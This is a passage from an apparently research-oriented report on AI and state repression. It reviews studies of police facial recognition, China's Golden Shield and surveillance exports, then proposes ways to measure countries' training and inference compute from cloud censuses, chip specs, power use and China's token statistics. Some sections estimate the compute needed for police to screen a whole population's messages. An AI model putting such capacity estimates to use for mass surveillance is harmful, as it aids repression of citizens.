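
The suppliers also benefited. Within two years of getting its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that police contracts gave them access to government data, such as street video, that they could use to train better models. A country that uses AI on its population can therefore get better at training AI, which makes the effects of training and inference harder to separate.

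### Repression with ordinary databases

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied an older system, China's Golden Shield Project. Its first phase connected police databases to internet monitoring tools and to identity scanners in hotels and stations. If a known petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

Xu argues that a dictator who can't tell radical opponents from moderate ones has to spend money on keeping everyone content. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper, so surveillance should lead to more arrests and less welfare spending.

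To test this, Xu compared changes in counties that had the system with changes in those that did not yet have it. About 40 of 320 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005. Their counties then spent 11.6% more on public security than the others did. A second model, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, puts the difference at 3.6%. If either model is right, the other is biased in a known direction, so Xu treats 3.6% as the lower bound and 11.6% as the upper bound.

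In the second phase, 660 counties tested street camera networks in three waves completed between 2008 and 2012. These counties each arrested about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others, a large effect when the average was 0.13. Welfare also grew more slowly in counties with surveillance, as Xu's theory predicts.

The difference in arrests had disappeared by 2017. Police may already have arrested most of the activists, or people may have learned to avoid surveillance. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people follow routine rules, but that this effect also weakens as people get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

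The first phase needed hardly any AI compute, since looking up a name in a database requires neither a trained model nor a specialised chip. Xu's results therefore support the view that data and police organisation can matter more than training or inference compute.

### Surveillance exports and repression abroad

A government can also buy surveillance AI from abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) records 1,636 deals made between 2008 and 2021. The technology was exported by 36 countries and imported by 136, so at least 100 countries acquired surveillance AI without exporting any. Most of them probably needed little training capacity of their own.

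China made 250 of the deals and the United States 215. Compared with its sales of other advanced technology, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports had no such bias.

Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a purchase in the same year. There was no such increase in the years before the unrest or in mature democracies. Yearly data can't show whether the unrest or the purchase came first within a year, but the Chinese quarterly data suggest that unrest did.

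In a study of 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese AI during unrest had larger declines in the quality of their elections. The study doesn't present this as a causal effect. The same governments also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest. The decline was about as large, though less certain, among buyers of American AI. Surveillance AI may be one of several things a government buys once it has decided on a crackdown.

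The study also looks at regime survival. Only one of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light importers. With just six transitions, chance alone would put at most one among the heavy importers about 11% of the time.

Chehoudi, in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, found few studies that compare AI's effect on democracy across countries. One of the newest is Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), which covers 153 projects, worth about $1.6 billion, by the Chinese company Huawei in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017. Carter and Carter used data from countries without a project to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country if it had not received one. In autocracies, the projects led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and punishment of people for what they wrote online. The projects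 had none of these effects in democracies, which suggests that courts, legislatures and a free press can limit how a government uses the same equipment.

Carter and Carter also found that market size, demand for cheap telecommunications and earlier Chinese aid explained better than regime type which countries received Huawei's projects. The surveillance trade, by contrast, is biased towards autocracies, and the difference is probably because much of what Huawei sells is general telecommunications equipment.

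In *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) report that progress in AI and communications technology hindered democracy in many countries over ten years. They argue that rulers gain more from these technologies than civil society does because rulers have better access to administrative resources. Their measure combines AI with communications technology, so the result could partly reflect phones and the internet.

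### What the studies count as AI

| Study | Measure of AI | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *AI-tocracy* | Police contracts with facial-recognition companies, and the companies' software | Images processed, and compute used for training |
| *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* | Deals between countries | The size of most deals, since prices are known for only about 5% |
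| Xu | Date on which a local system was complete | How much the police used it, and whether it included AI |
| Carter and Carter | Huawei projects | How much of the equipment was for surveillance |
| Chu and colleagues | AI and communications technology together | AI on its own |

Counts of contracts, deals and projects are closer to measuring inference than training, because they show that someone planned to use a system in a particular place. The supplier may have trained the model years earlier in another country. Software counts are closer to measuring training, but a company can register ten products built on one model.

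Spending is also a weak measure of computing power. ADF Magazine reports that Nigeria has invested more than $470 million in Chinese surveillance technology, the most of the 11 African countries in a recent study. Such spending also covers infrastructure, staff training and technical assistance.

Facial recognition needs so little compute that these studies could hardly have detected a compute shortage. One contract in *AI-tocracy* required a system covering at least 30 million people. At ResNet-50's 8 billion operations per picture, an H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak could process one photo of each person in about ten minutes. Training a network of that size on 10 million pictures, shown 20 times each, would take the same chip a few hours. Matching faces in live video takes more compute, but a lack of cameras, data or staff probably limited the police in these studies long before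 a lack of chips would have.

### Obstacles to comparing training and inference

A yearly dataset running through the end of 2026 has at most two years in which reading messages on a large scale was practical, because Chinese police began adopting language models widely in early 2025. The United States and China also account for nearly all frontier training, so comparing training compute worldwide is close to comparing those two countries with everyone else.

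*AI-tocracy* shows that unrest leads governments to buy AI, so a correlation between chips and repression could run in either direction. Using last year's chips to predict this year's repression helps only partly, because unrest often continues from one year to the next. Wealth can also produce a correlation, since an oil boom can pay for both a data centre and a larger police force, even if the data centre doesn't help the police.

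Training and inference compute also tend to rise together, since the same chips can do both. If two variables have a correlation of r, the uncertainty in each estimated effect is 1 ÷ √(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty is 3.2 times as large, and researchers would need about ten times as many independent observations to offset this.

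Measuring repression is difficult too. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), an MIT economist said that autocracies may look less violent if technology lets them discourage unrest early. A successful system could therefore reduce arrests, as may have happened in Xu's counties by 2017. Researchers would need to track arrests, protests, censorship and denied benefits separately.

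### A test that could separate them

A useful starting point would be a panel, which follows many countries over several years:

repression this year = a × log(training compute last year) + b × log(inference capacity last year) + country effect + year effect + controls

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, and the year effect removes changes that affect all countries equally. The controls should include income, recent unrest and security spending. Researchers should also try lags of two and three years, since police need time to connect their data. They should run the analysis separately for autocracies and democracies.

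If training compute is the better predictor, a should be clearly positive and b close to zero, and the reverse should hold if inference compute is. If institutions explain nearly everything, both should be close to zero. The results are informative only if the estimates are precise, because a short panel could easily miss a real effect.

The release of a strong open-weight model offers a sharper test. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, governments gained access to the same model without having to train it. If inference compute matters most, repression should then have risen faster in autocracies that already had many chips than in similar autocracies that had few. Later unrest can't have caused the chip stocks of 2024, although repression in chip-rich countries might have followed a different trend even without R1.

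Supply shocks could also help separate the effects of training and inference compute, but one shock may not be enough because it usually affects both. Suppose an export rule halves one country's training compute and reduces its inference capacity by 10%, while a memory shortage halves another country's inference capacity and reduces its training compute by 10%. If only inference matters and the coefficient b on the natural log of compute is 0.5, repression should fall by 0.05 points after the export rule and by 0.35 points after the memory shortage. If only training matters, the two figures should be swapped.

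American export rules have not provided a clean shock of this kind. The limits on arithmetic speed that led to the H20 slow both training and the use of models to read messages. Limiting the speed of links between chips would separate the two better, since chips with slow links can still run models. The H800 had slower links than the H100, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on H800s. Smuggling and foreign cloud services also weaken such a test, and the United States may choose which countries to restrict partly based on how their governments behave.

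Researchers could isolate the effect of inference compute by comparing prefectures within China, since all of them can use the same open-weight models. A new version of *AI-tocracy* could replace the number of police contracts with the computing power available to each police force, then test whether more computing power weakens the effect of weather on unrest. This would show whether inference capacity matters, but not whether it matters more than training compute.

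### Using compute in forecasts

A forecast of repression should start with known predictors, such as past repression, regime type, income and recent protests, and could then add the inference capacity available to the security services. Nobody has estimated the effect of that capacity, but if each tenfold increase raised the odds of a crackdown by half, one such increase would raise a 10% risk to about 14%.

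Inference capacity might also matter mainly in combination with other events, just as police AI in *AI-tocracy* mattered mainly when the weather favoured protest. Forecasters should therefore test whether shocks such as a sudden rise in food prices increase protest less where inference capacity is higher. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect AI to produce swings between tight and loose control, so forecasters should also check whether repression becomes more variable, even if its average level stays the same.

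Forecasters should fit the model on earlier years and test it on later ones. The case for inference capacity as a measure would be weaker if adding it did not improve the forecasts, or if the improvement disappeared once the model included cameras and police staff. The case for training compute would be weaker if autocracies that rely on foreign or open-weight models became as repressive as similar autocracies with their own frontier developers.

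Past coups are of little use for testing the argument about superior AI. Soldiers seized power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger in the early 2020s, and none of these countries had a frontier developer. Fitting a model to such cases would probably make training compute appear to prevent coups, but only because the United States and China have large amounts of it and have not had coups.

Forecasters could instead estimate the steps that an AI-enabled coup requires:

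risk = chance that a group gains exclusive AI × chance that it then attempts a coup × chance that it succeeds

Purely as an example, chances of 10%, 2% and 30% would give a risk of 0.06%. Training compute would mainly affect the first step, through the best model's lead over the models available to everyone else. Inference capacity would affect the last step in both directions, because plotters could run more copies of their model and the government could watch its officers more closely.

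Researchers could use simulated crises to partly test whether training compute and inference capacity help forecast coups. They could give one team a stronger model and the other team more copies of a weaker one. If the stronger model gave no advantage, that would count against using training compute to forecast coups. If extra copies made no difference to either plotters or defenders, forecasters would have little reason to include inference capacity.

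## Measuring a country's training and inference capacity from its hardware

Testing whether training or inference capacity predicts repression requires a figure for each in every country, but most published estimates give only one total. The broadest estimates come from customs records. Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so researchers can trace them from there to the importing countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

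China's share of the world's AI chips is larger than its share of computing power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same data that China has about 18% of the chips. The average chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

Smuggling can make even the total for a country's hardware wrong. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds that the gap fits a pattern of smuggling. At $35,000 per H100e, the gap would amount to about 90,000 H100e. Epoch AI also publishes figures on who owns AI chips, but these leave out smuggled chips. They also don't give the chips' locations, which may be outside the owner's country because companies can build data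 centres abroad.

A researcher who has corrected these errors and knows a country's stock of chips still has to work out how large a model the chips could train and how much text they could process or generate.

### The census of cloud regions

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first worldwide attempt to separate the two capacities, and it did so by chip type. It covered the cloud regions of six large providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area, where customers can rent computers. The researchers recorded from the providers' websites which Nvidia chips each region offered in October 2023. They found 187 regions in 39 countries; 101 of these, in 30 countries, offered AI chips.

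| Number of regions offering | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the AI chips counted | 22 | 27 | 52 |
| H100 (launched 2023) | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| A100 (launched 2020) | 18 | 9 | 21 |
| V100 (launched 2017) | 17 | 19 | 45 |

The researchers treated the A100 and H100 as chips for developing models, and the V100 as a chip mainly for running them. This put countries into three groups:

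- **Compute North.** The United States, China and 15 other countries had A100s or H100s and could train models.
- **Compute South.** Thirteen countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, had only V100s.
- **Compute Desert.** All remaining countries had no AI chips in these providers' regions.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues studied which governments could enforce rules on AI by regulating the data centres on their territory. They did not study repression, but the ten experts they interviewed gave a reason why training and inference capacity might spread differently. Developers can send a training job to the United States at little cost, so providers concentrated their best chips there. Voice assistants and similar services need servers near their users, so providers spread older chips more evenly.

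The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, turned the census into a regular method. Its paper *The geography of AI compute* describes a method designed to cover nine providers, which receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services. The pilot results come from the same 187 regions in 39 economies as the census. Thirteen OECD members could support both training and inference, and four (Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey, according to the census table) could support only inference. The census counted 17 countries able to support training because it also included China, Hong Kong, India and Singapore, which are not OECD members.

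These results describe October 2023, before most of today's AI chips existed. For its newest version, the OECD uses software to query the providers' systems and looks at availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region. It sorts chips into four tiers: chips that can train, tune and run models, chips that can tune and run them, chips that can only run them, and chips unfit for AI. Each zone gets the tier of its best chip. The OECD updates the data regularly, but for now the data cover seven providers and leave out Huawei. The list of chips also omits Huawei's Ascend and Nvidia's H20, two of the main chips that Chinese companies use for inference.

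### Why the type of chip says little

A chip that can train a model can also run it, so the census's "Compute North" was equipped for inference as well. The training and inference labels also go out of date. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020, and three years later the census classed the V100 as a chip for running models. The OECD has since put the V100 in the tier of chips that can also fine-tune models, the kind of training a censor is most likely to need.

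Neither method counts chips. A zone with eight H100s gets the same label as one with 80,000, although only the second could train a frontier model. Providers treat the quantities as highly confidential, and none of the experts would give Lehdonvirta and colleagues a number. The experts agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, so ranking countries by the number of such regions would have put China first.

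Public clouds also contain only part of a country's hardware. In the census, Finland had no cloud region with AI chips, but it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips. The census also left out the hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips that Meta was buying for its own use. Iran and Russia had no AI chips in the six providers' regions, but Iran has used AI cameras to enforce its dress code. The hardware most useful for domestic control may be the least likely to be counted, because armies and police forces rarely rent out their computers and the chips inside cameras are not rented out.

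A country may also not fully control the cloud regions on its territory. Amazon's data centres in Brazil are subject to Brazilian law, but American law lets investigators demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it. The Brazilian police could be cautious about using them for secret work.

### Measuring training capacity

A country's total chip stock can greatly overstate the model it could train, because a training run needs chips on one fast network. A better indicator is the largest well-connected cluster, expressed as the largest run it could finish in a set time:

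largest possible run = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

Comparing the largest data centres makes China look weaker than comparing total computing power does. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, which is a fourteenfold gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call Horinger one of China's largest data centres, so the gap could be smaller if China has a bigger one.

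A cluster's size indicates what training runs a country might be able to carry out, but the country also needs engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months. The largest known training run completed there is evidence that it has them. That run gives a lower bound on the country's training capacity, because developers can keep larger runs secret. Its size is often uncertain too, since developers rarely publish the exact compute.

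Existing databases come close to measuring this. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of each year's notable models by country, and splits a model's compute equally among countries if its developers are in more than one. A researcher would have to take the largest run instead of the sum, because ten small runs don't add up to a frontier model, and assign each run to the country where the chips were. If a French company trained a model on rented chips in Texas, Poleg's method would credit France, but the run wouldn't be evidence that France has a cluster of its own.

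Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run that matches the frontier today would be a twenty-fifth the size of a frontier run in two years. Researchers should therefore divide the compute used in each country's largest run by that of the largest run anywhere in the same year.

### Measuring inference capacity

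For inference, scattered chips can count together as long as each site has enough of them to hold the model. The indicator is the total throughput of all the country's chips, in tokens or finished tasks per day, for a stated model and a stated task. A researcher can calculate it in four steps:

1. Choose a model, the length of the input and the length of the output.
2. Use memory capacity to find how many requests a group of linked chips can handle at once. This is the group's memory minus the model's parameters, divided by the KV cache that each request needs.
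3. Use the arithmetic rate and the memory bandwidth to find how long those requests take, as in the earlier example of Kimi K2.6.
4. Multiply by the number of groups in the country and by the share of the theoretical speed that tests achieve.

Memory capacity matters because a group of chips that cannot hold the model cannot run it. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that needs about 1,053 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision. A server with eight H200s and a server with eight H100s both count as eight H100e, but only the H200 server, with 1,128 gigabytes, can hold the model. The H100 server has 640 gigabytes, so its operator has to compress the model or split it across two servers.

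The definition of the task has to include how long users will wait. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites tests of Nvidia's newest rack, Vera Rubin. With 1,536 requests at once, the rack generated nearly 49,000 tokens a second, but each user got only 32 tokens a second and some waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second, but the total was only 804. A police force working through yesterday's messages could use the first setting. A government chatbot would have to run somewhere between the two, so the same racks would generate fewer tokens in total.

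Equipment other than chips can change inference capacity severalfold. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour test by WEKA and Nebius in which eight Nvidia B300 chips ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 512 coding agents. Adding shared flash storage for the KV caches raised output 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of the input processing repeated work the chips had already done. The gain should be large for agents that repeatedly read the same long file, and close to zero for a filter that reads each message once. For investigative agents, an estimate based only on chips could therefore be several times too low or too high.

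### Epoch AI's inference index

In November 2026, Epoch AI published a standard index for comparing chips' inference performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) models each chip's performance from its arithmetic rate, memory and communication with other chips. The index keeps the workload fixed, so that differences in the score come from the hardware, and uses GB300-equivalents as its unit, so Nvidia's GB300 scores 1. An H100 scores about 0.04 on AI agent work because, according to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 can do roughly 25 times as much of it. In 8-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is only 2.5 times as fast as the H100.

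Part of the gap between the GB300 and the H100 comes from how the chips are linked. GB300s in racks of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon. The remaining factor of about 13, between the B300 and the H100, comes from memory and other differences.

A calculation shows how such a large factor can arise. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100 and 180 for the B200. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, which leaves 140 gigabytes for KV caches on eight H100s, or 17.5 per chip, and about 12,500 on 72 linked B200s, or 173 per chip. The B200 has 2.25 times the H100's memory, but in this arrangement it has about ten times as much room for batching requests.

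A researcher can measure a stock of chips by multiplying the number of each type by that type's score and adding the results. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used this method on worldwide sales data to find the growth mentioned earlier, which was 4.6-fold for AI agents and 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute.

Countries with the same total can therefore differ greatly. A country with 25,000 H100s and a country with 10,000 GB300s both have 25,000 H100e, but on Epoch AI's index the first has 1,000 GB300-equivalents and the second has 10,000. A country could also keep its share of world 8-bit compute while its share of capacity for AI agents fell by 43% in a year, if it matched the world's 2.6-fold growth by buying more of the same mix of chips it already had. Export controls could put a country in this position.

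The index is based on modelled chip performance, but tests show the same pattern. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which one GB300 in a 72-chip rack served 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 for an H200. This 41-fold difference is larger than the one Epoch AI estimates, even though the H200 has more memory than the H100. The results come from Nvidia, which has a strong incentive to choose a test that favours its new product.

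Control work includes screening short messages as well as running agents. H100e remains a fair unit for screening, where the GB300's advantage over the H100 should be closer to 2.5 times than 25 times. Researchers studying domestic control may need two inference figures, one for screening and one for agents or long reasoning.

### Two countries with the same total

Suppose country A has 100,000 H100s in a single cluster, and country B has 100,000 H200s at 50 sites, with 2,000 chips at each site and no fast links between sites. The two chips have the same arithmetic rate, so both countries have 100,000 H100e. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100.

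For training, we assume the chips run at 40% of their 16-bit peak for 90 days. For inference, we assume both governments use the same 70-billion-parameter model at 8-bit precision, which takes up 70 gigabytes and needs about 0.16 megabytes of KV cache per token. In the first of two tasks, the model reads a 1,000-token message and returns one word. In the second, it also writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering.

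| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100e) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total memory (terabytes) | 8,000 | 14,100 |
| Total memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 335,000 | 480,000 |
| Largest training run in 90 days (FLOP) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Messages labelled per day | 49 billion | 49 billion |
| Messages judged with long reasoning per day | 740 million | 1.16 billion |

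The number of labelled messages is the same because it depends on the chips' arithmetic speed. Labelling each message takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the table is based on the assumption that the chips reach 40% of their 8-bit peak.

How much long reasoning a server can do depends on its memory. A server with eight H100s has 570 gigabytes left after loading the model. Each message needs up to 1.76 gigabytes of cache, so the server can work on 323 messages at once. A server with eight H200s can work on 601. To write the next token for every message, a server reads the parameters and all the caches from memory, and the caches are half full on average. This takes 14.2 milliseconds on the H100s and 16.8 on the H200s, so in theory the H100 server can write at most about 22,800 tokens a second and the H200 server about 35,700. The table is based on the assumption that servers reach 30% of those speeds.

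Country B can judge 57% more messages, which is consistent with Wing's report that the H200 achieves up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a 70-billion-parameter model. The difference in memory bandwidth would be far greater if country B held its 100,000 H100e as H20s, which are weaker chips. It would then have about 670,000 chips and eight times country A's total bandwidth.

Country A can carry out a training run 50 times as large as country B's, with about 60% of the compute of the largest known run, but it would have no chips left for monitoring during that run. Country B could still train a model at one site with up to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the estimate given earlier for the model behind DeepSeek-R1, and would have 98% of its chips free. Country B is at least as well equipped to monitor its population if an open-weight model is good enough for the police, but country A has the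 advantage if control requires a model that nobody else will share.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate their computing power, electricity use and construction schedules. Buildings, cooling equipment and substations take months to build, so observers can detect new capacity before it is running. Similar tracking can cover China, as the Horinger estimate shows, though a government that wanted secrecy could withhold permits or use existing buildings.

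A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run, but its inference capacity also depends on which chips they are. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts, and each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts and each GB300 needs 2, including servers and cooling. The site could hold about 71,000 H100s or 50,000 GB300s. Its potential training compute would be about 71,000 H100e with the H100s or 125,000 with the GB300s, less than a factor of two apart. Its capacity to run agents would be about 2,900 or 50,000 GB300-equivalents. An observer who knows only the site's power can therefore estimate its potential training compute fairly well, but can tell very little about its capacity to run agents. Customs data and the building's date can help narrow down the chip type.

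Network equipment would be the best evidence that a site is for training, but it is inside the building, so a satellite image cannot distinguish one cluster of 100,000 chips from ten separate clusters of 10,000. Public tenders and purchases of switches and optical cables sometimes reveal how the chips are connected. Without these records, the size of a site gives only an upper limit on the size of its largest cluster.

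Changes in a site's power use could show whether its chips are training models or running them. Because the chips in a training run work and wait in step, the site's power demand can rise and fall within seconds. A chatbot's power demand changes over the day with the number of people using it. But an observer would need meter readings about every second, which normally only the operator or the grid company has. Batteries can also smooth out the swings, and a police force using a model to screen stored messages around the clock would draw power as steadily over the day as a training run. Power use is probably too weak a sign to rely on alone.

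Outside observation therefore works better for training than for inference. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large data centres, operating or under construction, of which three were in China. Together they represented about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. The largest training clusters are almost certainly at sites of this size. Most of the world's inference capacity could be at smaller sites. A ministry that needs only the 2,000 H100e estimated earlier for reading 1.4 billion people's messages could fit them into an ordinary office building with a three-megawatt supply.

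## Measuring inference from compute budgets and token counts

Researchers can estimate how much inference a country actually runs from what AI developers spend on computing and how many tokens their models process. Hardware estimates indicate only how much the country could run.

### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, but it probably used only a small part of the research half to train the models it released. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that part for OpenAI and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The estimates include post-training of the released model in the final training run.

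| Developer | Period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI calculated the cost of each final run from the arithmetic it took:

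cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training the model behind DeepSeek-R1 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the earlier estimate. On H800s running at 25% of their 16-bit peak, that would take 3.7 million chip-hours and cost $7.4 million at $2 an hour.

The shares in the table are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, the company's share falls to about 12%. The shares are also based on spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

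If final training runs took the same share of OpenAI's research compute in 2025 as in 2024, they used about 5% of its total compute, while other research used 45% and inference 50%. The size of a country's largest training run therefore leaves out most of the compute its developers needed to produce the model. A developer that copies known methods should be able to skip many of the experiments. Epoch AI thought this might explain why final runs took a higher share at MiniMax, but Z.ai is also behind the frontier and its share is close to OpenAI's. If copying does let developers skip most of that work, a government that wants last year's best model might need only a tenth of the compute the leaders used for research.

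Estimates of inference's share of AI computing vary widely, and they measure different things. Yicai cites McKinsey's figure that inference made up 47% of AI computing in 2025, measured by data-centre capacity, and will reach about 60% by 2030. It also cites Gartner's forecast that inference will account for $23.3 billion, or 55%, of the $42.3 billion that customers spend on AI computing in the cloud in 2026. Amazon's older estimate, for the work its own cloud customers did, was 90%. The boundary between training and inference is also unclear, because reinforcement learning runs a model in order to train it.

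### Who uses the world's AI chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The five were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta. Manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by then, but new chips take time to install. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s were running if installation took one quarter, or about 12 million if it took two.

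Epoch AI's newer data put these five at 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million, so "less than half" holds only if operators install chips fairly quickly.

The estimates for single companies come from indirect evidence. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides that power among the types of chip Nvidia was selling at the time and arrives at 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million.

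For Anthropic, the two kinds of evidence agree less well. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI relies mainly on the power figure and estimates that Anthropic had over a million H100e. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the low bill. Estimates of a ministry's computing power based on spending alone are likely to have errors of this size.

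The owners of the other ten million or so H100e include smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and companies that use AI for images, biology or recommendations. Recommendations use a lot of compute. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, and by outside estimates from the middle of that year, it used about half of its capacity to choose posts and advertisements.

It is also hard to tell from company data how much inference each country uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only American developers, and their data centres process requests from all over the world. A ministry in Brazil that uses Claude adds to Anthropic's inference, probably on chips in another country.

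### China's official token count

China is unusual in publishing a national figure for inference. Its National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, announces how many tokens the country's AI models process on an average day.

| Date | Tokens per day |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion |
| Start of 2025 | over 1 trillion |
| End of June 2025 | over 30 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion |
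| March 2026 | over 140 trillion |
| June 2026 (state television) | over 500 trillion |

*我国日均词元调用量突破140万亿* (王, 2026) reports the agency's figures for early 2024, the end of 2025 and March 2026. The agency's head, Liu Liehong, gave the June 2025 figure at a press conference, which TechNode covered in *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025).

The figure for June 2026 is less certain. 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* took it from a state television report in August that named no agency. In November, a blue book for the World Internet Conference still used the March figure, according to CNR's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍* (2026). A rise from 140 to 500 trillion tokens a day would be 3.6-fold growth in three months, after 1.4-fold in the previous three. Some of that growth could be real, since Tencent told reporters that its Hunyuan 3 model processed 68 times more tokens in its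 first week than Hunyuan 2 had, according to TechNode. But the June figure may also include more kinds of use than the agency counts. Until the agency confirms it, the March figure is safer to use.

Even the older figures are hard to reconcile. *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿* (刘 and 刘, 2026) gives the agency's total for 2025 as 21,100 trillion tokens, an average of 58 trillion a day. If use rose steadily to about 30 trillion a day by the end of June, the first half contributed at most 5,400 trillion, and the second half must have averaged about 85 trillion a day. That would require use to nearly triple soon after June and then grow slowly until December. The annual total may instead include sources that the June figure left out.

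The announcements don't define the token count precisely. A Chinese character corresponds to one or two tokens, according to 人民日报 (2026), but neither 王 nor 刘 and 刘 say whether the total includes both input and output, or whether it includes reasoning that users never see. The totals are so large that they probably include input.

It is also unclear how the agency collects token counts. Its annual survey of data resources had 14,400 valid responses for 2024, according to 全国数据资源统计调查工作组's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, and that edition added questions about AI. The survey forms in the National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025) have lines for the number of models a company has and how often people use them, but none for tokens. The agency probably gets the counts directly from large AI companies.

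### China's tokens and the world's

The March figure works out to 100,000 tokens per day for each of 1.4 billion people. Reading 5,000 tokens a day from each person, as in the earlier estimate for messages, would add 5%. Watching every American camera would take six times as many tokens as China's models processed.

The best available estimate of the world total, from the research newsletter Exponential View, is 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. China's March figure would be about a third of this, although China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Chinese developers may run smaller models that need fewer chips per token, or the two totals may cover different things. China's June figure is larger than the world total. World use was growing about tenfold a year, so it had probably doubled by June, but China would still have accounted for about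 half of it.

Google alone comes close to China's total. It reported 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its services, or about 104 trillion a day, and many of them probably come from the short summaries above its search results. A high token count can therefore come from many requests that each take little compute.

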